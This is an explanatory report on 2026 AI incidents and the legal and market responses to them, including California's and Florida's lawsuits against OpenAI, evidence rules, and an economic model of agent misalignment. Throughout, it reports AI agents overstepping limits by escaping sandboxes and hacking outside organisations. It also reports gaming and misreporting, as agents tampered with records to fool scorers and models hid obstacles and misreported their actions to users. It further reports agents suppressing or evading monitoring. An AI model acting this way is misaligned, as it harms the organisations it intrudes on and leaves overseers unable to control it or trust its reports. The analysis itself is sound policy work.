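Journalists often described these events as models going rogue. According to the headline of Osmonbekov's article, Meta admitted that its agents had "gone rogue", although Meta had blamed a testing firm's misconfiguration. Fatimah's (2026) *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* attributed that description to OpenAI but quoted its chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the event "a significant security incident".

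Suppose a dog-sitter leaves a gate open, and the dog runs out and bites a neighbour. People who blame the open gate will hold the sitter mainly responsible and see a better latch as the remedy, while people who blame the dog will ask how the owner trained it and whether it is safe to walk in the park.

Calling a break-in a "containment failure" blames particular people for a particular mistake, such as leaving a connection open or not reading the logs. This often does a company less damage than blaming the model, though it may sound worse. The company can seal the test environment, which its customers never use, and if a contractor made the mistake, the contractor takes much of the blame. Meta's statement described Irregular's misconfiguration before the model's conduct.

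The phrase "rogue model" blames the model, and it raises a question that matters more to customers, which is whether the model they buy might still tend to ignore limits. Yet the phrase can also excuse the developer. A rogue employee is one whose employer did not approve of the misconduct, so the word suggests that the model let the company down. But the company chose the training, and a model cannot pay damages. "Misaligned" is more useful because it directs attention to the developer's intentions and training.

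The evidence supports different descriptions of the cases. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment, and many knew that the attack was wrong, so both the containment and the model failed. Both also failed with Opus 4.7, although the connection was already open. If Google's account is right, Gemini's case was mainly a failure of containment. According to Rediff, Google's critics saw a serious breakdown in containment. They could accept that the model had stopped properly and still reject Google's view that the event was too minor to disclose. There is too little public evidence to judge Meta's case.

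The Record expected the Hugging Face attack to raise questions about liability, and California's Attorney General later presented his own interpretation of these events in court.

### Why California did not require a report

No California rule required these disclosures. The state said the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, although OpenAI notified the EU of it (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

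The state's position is understandable given the wording of SB 53. The attack caused no reported deaths or injuries and fell far short of the law's threshold for catastrophe, so only the category for deception could apply. The agents had tried to falsify records, and the exclusion for designed tests might not have covered a test of hacking. But the law also requires the deception to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

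OpenAI came close to conceding that last point when it described the attack as a warning to the world about loss of control. But METR found that the agents' stated reason for tampering was always to fool the automated scorer, not people, which makes it harder to argue that they were deceiving OpenAI to escape its oversight. A regulator could reasonably have decided either way, but the state's decision meant that SB 53's 15-day deadline never applied.

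Senator Scott Wiener responded that Governor Newsom had made a mistake in choosing SB 53 over the broader SB 1047. The July 2025 draft of SB 53, which defined incidents more broadly, would also have come closer to covering the attack. OpenAI has since called for changes to SB 53.

### The Medicare case

OpenAI was slower to report a later case, which involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, between ten and forty days later. OpenAI later called its response "not good enough".

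In July OpenAI had taken a day to tell Hugging Face and the public. One difference is that Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit. OpenAI had also said on 28 July that it would keep directly notifying the owners of services where its models had accessed other accounts.

OpenAI's blog post of 26 August does little to prevent such delays. The company listed clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who must respond and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, it expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. It set no time limit for telling the organisation whose systems a model had entered.

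"Not good enough" is a more direct admission of fault than "unprecedented" or "warning shot", because it is a criticism of the people who handled the incident rather than of the model's behaviour. But a prompt warning may matter more to the affected organisation than how the developer describes the incident, because until the warning arrives the organisation has no reason to change its passwords or check what the intruder has seen.

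## California's lawsuit against OpenAI: safety publications used as evidence

California officials decided that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated it anyway, and on 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI under two much older laws. Much of his evidence comes from OpenAI. He uses the company's admissions about its models to argue that it knew of the danger, and its promises about its safeguards to argue that it misled people. No court has ruled on either argument.

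### From subpoena to lawsuit

The state served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, at the end of September. International Business Times UK dates it to October, but the California Attorney General announced it on 30 September in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered him with publicly available material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with his office. A year earlier, Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that Bonta felt "encouraged"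 after talking to Sam Altman about children who use ChatGPT.

According to Bonta, OpenAI told his office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the company had made 27 such incidents public by the day of the lawsuit.

### The two claims

The first claim rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove that a practice was fraudulent under this law, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public. Unlike in an ordinary fraud case, it doesn't have to show that OpenAI intended to deceive or that anyone lost money by believing the statements. The law has no exception like SB 53's for reasonable statements made in good faith, and it applies to risks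 of any size.

The state still needs statements that are specific enough to be misleading. Courts usually dismiss vague boasting, which lawyers call puffery, because no reasonable person relies on it. "We take safety seriously" is probably puffery, while "staff monitor every test" is a claim a court can check. The statements must also count as commercial speech. In 2002 the California Supreme Court held that Nike's public defence of working conditions in its suppliers' factories counted, even though it appeared in press releases and letters. OpenAI's public assurances about how it tests its models look similar, but the company could argue that a research paper is different.

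The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state must show that the interference is substantial and unreasonable, so the court weighs the harm against the social value of the conduct. California argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the value of unsafe testing. OpenAI will probably call the testing safety research, since it removed safeguards in the July test to find out how dangerous its models were. How the court weighs the harm against the value may depend on whether the company could have learned as much in a better-sealed environment.

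What OpenAI knew is important to the nuisance claim. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a judgment against paint manufacturers that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was hazardous. Bonta would have a similar case if he could show that OpenAI knew its agents might escape and attack others but ran the tests anyway.

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, remove the alleged nuisance and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total depends on what counts as a violation. If each incident counts as one, penalties for 80 incidents would come to 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. If each person who received a misleading assurance counts as one, the maximum could run into billions of dollars. In 2022 an appeal court upheld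 penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading material about pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

### Which statements the state relies on

AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) gives the length of the filing as 31 pages. Some of the statements in it are admissions, which the state uses to show that OpenAI knew its models could misbehave and its controls could fail:

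- OpenAI told the Attorney General's office about the losses of control during testing, more than 80 of them.
- It has warned of cyberattacks by AI for nearly a decade.
- In early October it reported that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.
- About a month later, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

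The last two come from the account in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The other statements are assurances, which the state calls misleading:

- OpenAI ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight.
- It monitored its models robustly.
- Its sandboxes were strong enough to stop a model from breaking out and causing damage.
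- It put appropriate safeguards in place throughout development.

The state's case for deception depends on matching OpenAI's assurances to its safety publications. For example, OpenAI promised robust monitoring, then reported in October that its own agents could switch monitoring off. That report does not prove that the promise was misleading when OpenAI made it, because the company may have discovered the weakness only in the autumn. The assurances most open to challenge are those that OpenAI made or left in place after its staff saw agents escaping in May, June and early July.

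"Lost control" is the state's summary of the 80 incidents, and the opening pages of the complaint do not quote OpenAI using those words. The incidents may range from an agent reaching a website it should not have reached to the attack on Hugging Face. IBTimes UK points out that the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. The gap between 27 and 80 does not prove concealment either, since OpenAI may still have been investigating some cases or telling the organisations affected. The gap would be more damaging if OpenAI had implied that its published list was complete.

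*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists more specific allegations. They include earlier incidents at RubyGems, which distributes software packages, at the German site DseWiki, and at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Agents also allegedly gained control of the system that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys, and some allegedly reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses in other organisations' systems.

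An incident on 20 September could help either side. After OpenAI had announced what it called security hardening, an agent allegedly escaped its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, which supports its claim that it monitors its models. But no automatic control stopped the run, and it continued for another two hours until people intervened.

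Bonta also disputes the popular account of the July attack, rejecting "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and blaming an internal culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. This brings the case within familiar law, because courts often hear claims that a company ignored a known hazard. It also lets the state accept almost everything OpenAI has published about its models' behaviour and dispute only who was at fault.

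### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the state seemed to be targeting his company alone for a problem that all the big AI developers had found. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand misaligned behaviour, citing its technical report, the independent reviews, stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions.

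There is good evidence that the problem is common. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute found that every model it tested tried to cheat in at least some cases. Anthropic, Meta and Google models also broke into real organisations' systems. Four days before Bonta sued, advocacy groups including Public Citizen sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and OpenAI for unfair competition. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they allege, among other incidents, that an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

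However, OpenAI cannot fully defend itself by showing that other laboratories had the same problem. If every major laboratory knew that models cheat in hacking tests, an escape was easier to foresee, and Bonta's argument depends on foreseeability. The comparison would help OpenAI more if it showed that the company had taken the same precautions as careful rivals. It would also support a complaint of unequal treatment, although the law generally allows a state to sue one offender before others. OpenAI's incident was the largest, and the best documented, partly because OpenAI and its reviewers published so much about it.

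The case had barely begun by December 2026. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Bonta's newsletter of 22 November, which repeated that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", but reports no action by the court. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a lawsuit, so OpenAI's formal answer was due in mid-December at the earliest.

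### The rules that make wording costly

Courts generally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. California's Evidence Code makes an exception when a party's own statements are used against it. Bonta can therefore use OpenAI's blog posts and system cards to prove what they admit. The exception doesn't let OpenAI use its own reassuring statements to prove that its safeguards worked, so it would normally need witnesses who can be questioned.

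In California, the exception covers an employee's statement only if that person had authority to speak for the company. Bonta's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. An official report is clearly the company's statement, but an employee's warning may not be.

A second rule gives limited protection to companies that fix a problem. Under section 1151 of the Evidence Code, a plaintiff can't use later repairs to prove negligence or other blameworthy conduct. Without the rule, a company might leave a hazard in place for fear that plaintiffs would use the fix as proof of fault. But a plaintiff may use the repair for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it. In 1974 the California Supreme Court refused to apply the rule to strict product liability,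 where fault does not matter. It is uncertain whether the rule would help OpenAI against an unfair competition claim, which doesn't require negligence.

Under the rule on later repairs, OpenAI might be able to keep out evidence that it built stronger sandboxes after July. The rule gives much less protection to its statement that early warning signs "should have" triggered a faster response, because that statement is an admission about the past rather than a repair.

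A third rule lets each side obtain the other's internal records during discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. The state can demand emails, chat messages, drafts and test logs, and can question staff under oath. It could compare each published sentence with earlier drafts and ask who changed it. The state says it received little of this material under its subpoena, but a judge can now order OpenAI to hand it over.

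Legal privilege is the main limit on discovery. It protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers for the purpose of legal advice, but not the underlying facts, so telling a lawyer that a model altered its logs does not make the logs secret. Copying a safety memo to a lawyer does not by itself make the memo privileged. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had directed the firm's work. The court found the bank would have needed much the same report for business reasons.

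Privilege can also make a company less safe. A report is most likely to stay privileged if lawyers commission it and few people read it, but engineers need to read it to prevent another incident.

### How a frank report helps a plaintiff, and how a mild one can help more

Consider again the invented developer whose model altered activity logs in 14 of 200,000 internal sessions to hide unauthorised access. The developer later releases the model, which breaks into a customer's records and covers its tracks. The customer sues. If the developer had published the frank sentence, which disclosed the 14 cases and what the model was hiding, the case might go as follows:

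1. The customer's lawyers quote the sentence in their complaint, so they have specific facts from the start and the case is harder to dismiss early.
2. They use it at trial as the developer's own statement.
3. It proves that the developer knew the model could hide its conduct, which makes the later harm foreseeable.
4. They argue that the developer released the model anyway.

The sentence also helps the developer. It is hard to claim that a company hid a risk it had announced, and the developer can argue that it had warned the customer.

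Suppose that the developer had published the mild sentence instead, that the model "produced inaccurate logs" in rare cases and the safeguards "remained effective". The case would start more weakly but could end much worse for the developer:

1. The complaint contains few facts, and the judge may dismiss it.
2. If it survives, discovery turns up the safety team's memo, which calls the behaviour deliberate concealment.
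3. The memo proves the same knowledge that the frank report would have proved.
4. Read beside the published sentence, the memo also supports a claim of deception, which the frank report would have undermined.
5. The judge or jury becomes less likely to believe the developer's other assurances.

In an invented example, a plaintiff who can prove only knowledge wins 50, and one who can also prove deception wins 150. If the frank report gives the plaintiff an 80 per cent chance of proving knowledge, it costs the developer 0.8 × 50 = 40 on average. If the mild sentence leaves a 20 per cent chance that the memo comes out and the plaintiff wins, it costs 0.2 × 150 = 30. The mild sentence costs more than the frank report once that chance exceeds about 27 per cent.

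Investigators and informants therefore matter as much as the penalties. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that he alleged OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. Such discouragement would make a memo less likely to come out. If the memo honestly called the logs a software fault, it would support the mild sentence, and discovery would help the developer.

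The plaintiff's lawyers in one private case are already using both OpenAI's admissions and its assurances against it. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, harmed a man whose mental health was deteriorating. The lawyers write that OpenAI "later admitted" that the model had leaned towards "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers. OpenAI published that explanation in 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering. Section 1151 might keep the withdrawal out of a negligence case, but it is much less likely to protect the explanation. The lawyers also quote Altman's promise, after a safety researcher's criticism, that "we have a lot more to do", and call it a hollow assurance.

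### Florida's suit and the federal inquiry

Florida had sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. Its suit also combines claims of deceptive practices and public nuisance, but concerns ChatGPT's users. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as trustworthy, reliable and safe while knowing that it was dangerous. The alleged harms include suicides, help for mass shooters and addiction among children. Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable. That risk could make executives more careful about reassuring statements than a fine on the company would.

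Advertising is important to Florida's case. One campaign showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, and another showed it pricing products and diagnosing mechanical problems for a family tamale business. Florida complains that the adverts do not disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes. As evidence of such mistakes, the state cites a study in which AI assistants misrepresented the news about 45 per cent of the time, though this figure covers several companies' products.

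OpenAI could reply that it has never hidden its models' tendency to make things up. Its system cards report how often this happens, and the ChatGPT window warns users to check important information. Florida could answer that these admissions prove OpenAI knew, and that people who saw the adverts do not read system cards. A frank technical document may therefore do little to protect a company whose marketing gives the opposite impression.

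Florida's complaint also shows how useful public statements are to plaintiffs, who can quote them without an insider or a subpoena. Florida makes its allegations about OpenAI's public statements on personal knowledge, and all its others only "upon information and belief", which is a weaker basis. California makes all its allegations on that weaker basis.

| | California | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 16 November 2026 | 1 June 2026 |
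| Main subject | testing of unreleased models | ChatGPT and its users |
| Statements called misleading | assurances about monitoring, sandboxes and safeguards | marketing of ChatGPT as safe and reliable |
| Who faces the harm | businesses, institutions and anyone online | users, including children |
| Chief executive as defendant | no | yes |

Florida's deception claim is more familiar because it concerns adverts, which are meant to persuade people to use a product. California has to show that assurances about tests mattered to members of the public, most of whom never saw the tested models. Its advantage is that it can cite OpenAI's own figures and an attack that OpenAI admits. At least eight states are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press.

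The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, is also looking into AI developers. An official confirmed to Reuters at the end of September that the inquiry covered Anthropic, OpenAI and others. The inquiry is not an accusation of wrongdoing. The agency has long treated a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably about something that matters to their choices. An understated system card could meet that test if customers relied on its conclusions. The agency often settles such cases with an order that requires regular outside assessments, and a company that breaks the order can face large fines. An inquiry into several developers would also let the agency compare how each company described similar behaviour, which the public cannot do from published documents alone.

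### Franker or quieter?

Developers have reason to fear that California will use their next admission against them. OpenAI published its finding about the supervision of more capable models in early November, and within about two weeks the state had made the finding part of its case. Disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that summer brought "fierce criticism" and calls from lawmakers of both parties for new scrutiny (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Critics would have had less to quote if the companies had published nothing.

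Nike's experience after the 2002 ruling supports this worry. The company said it would not publish its next corporate responsibility report and would limit its public comments on the subject in California. It settled the case in 2003. In 2005, however, it published a report naming more than 700 of its suppliers' factories, far more than it had disclosed before. The lawsuit seems to have made Nike quieter only while it was under way, and pressure from campaigners and customers continued throughout.

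OpenAI has so far kept publishing safety findings despite the prospect of a lawsuit. It released its report on suppressed alerts shortly after the state served its subpoena, and its supervision research about a month after that, though both could hurt it in court. The company may have already decided to publish them when the subpoena arrived, or may have expected investigators to find the same facts anyway. But Bonta says its answers to the subpoena contained little that was new apart from the figure of 80. OpenAI may be willing to publish findings on its own terms but unwilling to hand over records that let others interpret them.

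The state's investigation also raised the number of publicly known incidents from 27 to more than 80. If a court order or settlement required OpenAI to report future incidents to the state, the company would no longer decide for itself whether to disclose them.

How developers respond will probably depend on which claim succeeds. If Bonta wins on deception, companies' lawyers would have reason to cut unsupported assurances from system cards, which would make the cards more accurate without removing any findings. If he wins only on nuisance, with OpenAI's admissions as the main proof that it knew of the danger, lawyers may cut the findings instead. A judge could reduce that risk by basing a nuisance ruling on the internal warnings of May, June and July, which OpenAI had regardless of what it published.

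## GPT-6.1 Astra, rivals and investors: when a developer says a finding is serious

On 28 September 2026, seven weeks before California sued it, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests. Developers usually report misaligned behaviour in a model they are about to sell and explain why they think it is acceptable. OpenAI instead gave up a launch while its rivals went on releasing models and both it and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

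### What OpenAI measured and what it said

Most of the details come from a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose its actions. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it also carried on with projects without asking permission and relied on outside tools when that was unsafe.

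The model had improved in one respect. Jain said it showed less "model laziness", the habit of slacking when a task becomes difficult. A model that gives up less easily may also be less likely to stop at a limit. OpenAI had already named persistence as one cause of the Hugging Face attack.

These accounts give no rates, so readers cannot tell how often the model misreported its work, how much worse it was than GPT-6 Astra or what standard OpenAI had set. Because OpenAI did not release the model, SB 53 did not require a public report of its test results.

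Jain's wording was mild compared with the headlines. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, Gangwar (2026) wrote that the model had "lied, cheated, and accessed apps without permission". But OpenAI's decision to give up the launch was better evidence than its wording of how seriously it took the finding, because a company that privately thought the finding trivial would have had little reason to cancel it.

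OpenAI still had new products to sell after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. It had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before the announcement. The system cards listed in OpenAI's *Deployment safety* show that it also released GPT-6.1 Terra. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*, OpenAI planned to keep the shelved model's base and train it further for later versions of GPT-6.

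On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) does not make clear whether the new model was developed from the shelved one. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", where a blocker is an obstacle that holds up a task. In the card's summary, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports to users. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning.

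OpenAI had therefore shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work, then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was worse than GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. GPT-6.2 Astra's shortfall may have been much smaller. If OpenAI published the two models' scores side by side, readers could see whether the model had improved or OpenAI had lowered its standard.

### Why OpenAI held the model back

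The simplest explanation is that the results were bad enough. OpenAI had promoted GPT-6 Astra partly on its improved behaviour. It reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of its staff's programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.1 Astra would have reversed some of that progress. Jain's description is also specific, and OpenAI's plan to train the model further makes sense if it believed the fault was real and could be fixed.

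Legal scrutiny had also made a release riskier. Florida had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, California's investigation was under way, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. Releasing a model that OpenAI knew was more deceptive would have given all three stronger arguments.

But the legal pressure was greater in November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the day after California sued. The system card disclosed several ways the model was worse than its predecessor. If fear of lawsuits had been the main reason for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI would probably have delayed GPT-6.2 Astra too, or published less about it. Legal scrutiny may still have affected how bad a result OpenAI was willing to release.

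Waiting cost OpenAI less because it already had a recent model, GPT-6 Astra, to sell. Suppose, with invented figures, that GPT-6.1 Astra would have brought in $1 billion during the seven weeks between the announcement and the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, but that customers would have spent $800 million of it on GPT-6 Astra anyway. The delay would then have cost $200 million. The real loss is unknown. Even with a lower cost, OpenAI would have had no reason to wait without a bad result or some other worry about the model.

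Shelving the model may also have been good publicity. Earlier that month Sam Altman had agreed with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the industry should slow down, and the decision showed that he meant it. But the coverage was unflattering. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, and Gangwar both put the deception in the headline on the day of OpenAI's developer conference. If OpenAI had been looking for praise, it would probably have chosen a different day and a less embarrassing fault.

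The best-supported explanation is that poor test results prompted the decision and GPT-6 Astra made it commercially feasible. Without the test scores, it is harder to judge how much the law contributed.

### Do rivals punish frankness or reward it?

A developer that calls a finding serious may be punished for it, because customers can switch to one that reports fewer problems or releases sooner. Anthropic launched a new model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on the day OpenAI shelved its own. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* predicts that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first, analysts could call Anthropic slow and too safe even if its caution was right. Dependence on large customers adds to the pressure. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), two customers provided nearly a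 quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and neither had a long-term contract.

OpenAI's later sales give this argument only weak support. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reported annualised revenue of $50 billion at the end of November. That was about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below OpenAI's own forecast. But the Journal's sources mainly blamed a lukewarm reception for GPT-6.2 rather than the missing October release.

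The opposite argument is that alarming findings can help a developer by making its models seem more capable. If a developer warns that its model can break into servers, buyers may conclude that it is very good at programming. A shelved model can make the rest of the range look more advanced, and investors may take the warning as a sign of what future products will be able to do.

A finding of misbehaviour can advertise a model's abilities or reveal a flaw. Customers might pay for skill at hacking or at working for hours without help. A tendency to hide obstacles is a defect in the product, since a manager who hands work to an AI agent needs to know whether it finished the job. GPT-6.1 Astra's reported failings were of both kinds, because it was more persistent but less truthful about its work. Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that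 the immediate question for investors was what model misbehaviour meant for the companies' ability to grow.

Investors did not clearly reward OpenAI for shelving the model. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), a Brazilian report relaying the Financial Times, says that OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion in September at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but by December was struggling to raise $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. OpenAI's heavy losses and falling technology shares explain much of this, so the figures do not show that shelving the model hurt the company.

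### A model of how markets restrain misaligned AI

Both arguments assume that markets respond to misaligned behaviour. In the working paper *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, examines when they would. The paper studies AI agents that waste their owners' computing capacity and does not cover developers' disclosures, but it helps to show which kinds of misbehaviour a developer has a commercial reason to prevent.

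In the basic version, each firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent devotes an amount *a* to useful work and diverts an amount *b* to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. The owner knows that the agent has mixed motives but cannot enforce the split. The agent chooses the split that maximises

*m* × profit(*a*) + *ψ* log(1 + *b*/*b*₀)

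The first term is the profit that the firm expects to keep, and the second is the agent's score on the unauthorised task. The number *ψ* measures how much the agent values that score, and *b*₀ controls how quickly extra effort on it stops paying off. The factor *m* is the expected share of profit left after a possible disaster that hits every firm. If *X* is the total capacity that all agents divert, the probability of the disaster is

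*q* = 1 − e^(−*ξX*)

where *ξ* measures how sensitive the risk is to diversion. The disaster leaves only a fraction *ρ* of output, so *m* = 1 − *q* + *ρq*.

Prices restrain the agents because useful computing becomes more valuable as it becomes scarce. In Pinter's numerical example, output is *a*^0.2. Cutting useful capacity from 1 to 0.5 reduces output by about 13 per cent but raises the value of one more unit from 0.20 to about 0.35. Firms also want fewer workers, so wages fall and useful work becomes more profitable. An agent that cares at all about profit then has a stronger reason to return to useful work.

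The risk of disaster pushes the other way, because it reduces profits but not the agent's test score. The more the other agents divert, the likelier the disaster becomes, the less profit the firm expects to keep and the less reason each agent has to do useful work. If this effect is strong enough, the same economy can settle at very different levels of diversion. With *ξ* = 5, *ρ* = 0.01, *ψ* = 0.023 and *b*₀ = 0.1, Pinter finds three possible outcomes:

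| Share of capacity diverted | Probability of disaster | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| about 3% | about 14% | yes |
| about 35% | about 83% | no |
| about 87% | about 99% | yes |

The probabilities follow from the formula for *q*. If agents divert 3 per cent, people can expect to keep about 86 per cent of what the economy would produce with no diversion, but that falls to less than 2 per cent if agents divert 87 per cent. An agent with a small enough *ψ* diverts nothing as long as the others divert nothing, so it can have a misaligned aim without acting on it.

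In Pinter's basic economy, firms can also invest too much in AI, because each investor treats the risk of disaster as fixed even though their combined investment raises it. In an example with two industries, the market invests too little in one. Spending more on checking the agents does not always help, because it can push up wages and make useful work less profitable. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to checking can make people better off.

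To estimate the size of these effects, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values. Their central estimates gave a single outcome with little diversion and little extra danger from the shared risk, but their adverse scenarios implied much greater losses. He treats the exercise as exploratory. It is weak evidence about misalignment because the estimates came from the kind of system whose misalignment is in question.

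The distinction between private and shared losses applies fairly directly to developers. If a model misreports its work, the customer suffers and may stop paying, so the developer has a commercial reason to fix the fault or hold the model back. If the model breaks into a stranger's server, the victim bears most of the harm. Anthropic warned investors of a shared loss of this kind, in which a serious incident involving any company's AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation for all of them, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Suppose such an incident would cost the industry $100 billion, and a developer with a quarter of the market would bear $25 billion of that. That developer would not spend $40 billion to prevent it, although the industry as a whole would gain if it did.

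### What a share offering changes

Anthropic sent US regulators a confidential draft of its offering documents on 1 June 2026, published them in late October and listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), it sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial offering. OpenAI also filed confidentially in June but has not published a prospectus. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) linked the delay to AI safety, and Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, quotes Altman calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public". By December OpenAI was aiming to list in the first half of 2027, according to Exame.

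A public offering exposes a company to a much stricter law on misleading statements than any that covers system cards. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the registration statement, the filing that includes the prospectus, was false on a material point or omitted a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They do not have to prove that the company was careless or meant to deceive. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company cannot.

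If Anthropic's shares had fallen to $50 by the time investors sued, a loss of $33 on each of 980 million shares would total about $32 billion, whereas the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The company could reduce the damages by proving that something else had caused the fall. Investors must also trace their shares to the registration statement, as the US Supreme Court confirmed in a 2023 case about Slack, the messaging company. That may be hard for anyone who bought on the open market, because existing holders could sell about 3.6 billion other shares early, some from the first day, according to The Tech Portal.

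Most of what a developer says about misalignment is opinion, and the main ruling on opinions in offering documents is the Supreme Court's 2015 decision on Omnicare, a company that supplied drugs to nursing homes. Omnicare had told investors that it believed its contracts were legal. The US government later sued it over payments from drug manufacturers. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can still break the law in three ways:

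- the company does not actually hold it;
- it contains a false fact, such as a reference to a test that never took place;
- the company omits facts about how it formed the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume.

The Court gave the example of a company that calls its conduct lawful without having consulted a lawyer. It also considered a company whose six senior lawyers approved a practice while one junior lawyer had doubts. Leaving out the junior lawyer's doubts would not make the company's opinion misleading, even if that lawyer proved right.

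The invented developer whose model hid unauthorised access in 14 internal sessions might have said in its prospectus, "We believe that our monitoring reliably detects misuse of our systems by our own models." If its managers had written this without consulting the safety team, the sentence would mislead investors about the basis for the belief, even if the managers were sincere. If most of the team had agreed and one researcher had objected, the sentence would probably be lawful. This standard resembles SB 53's good-faith exception, but investors can enforce it themselves.

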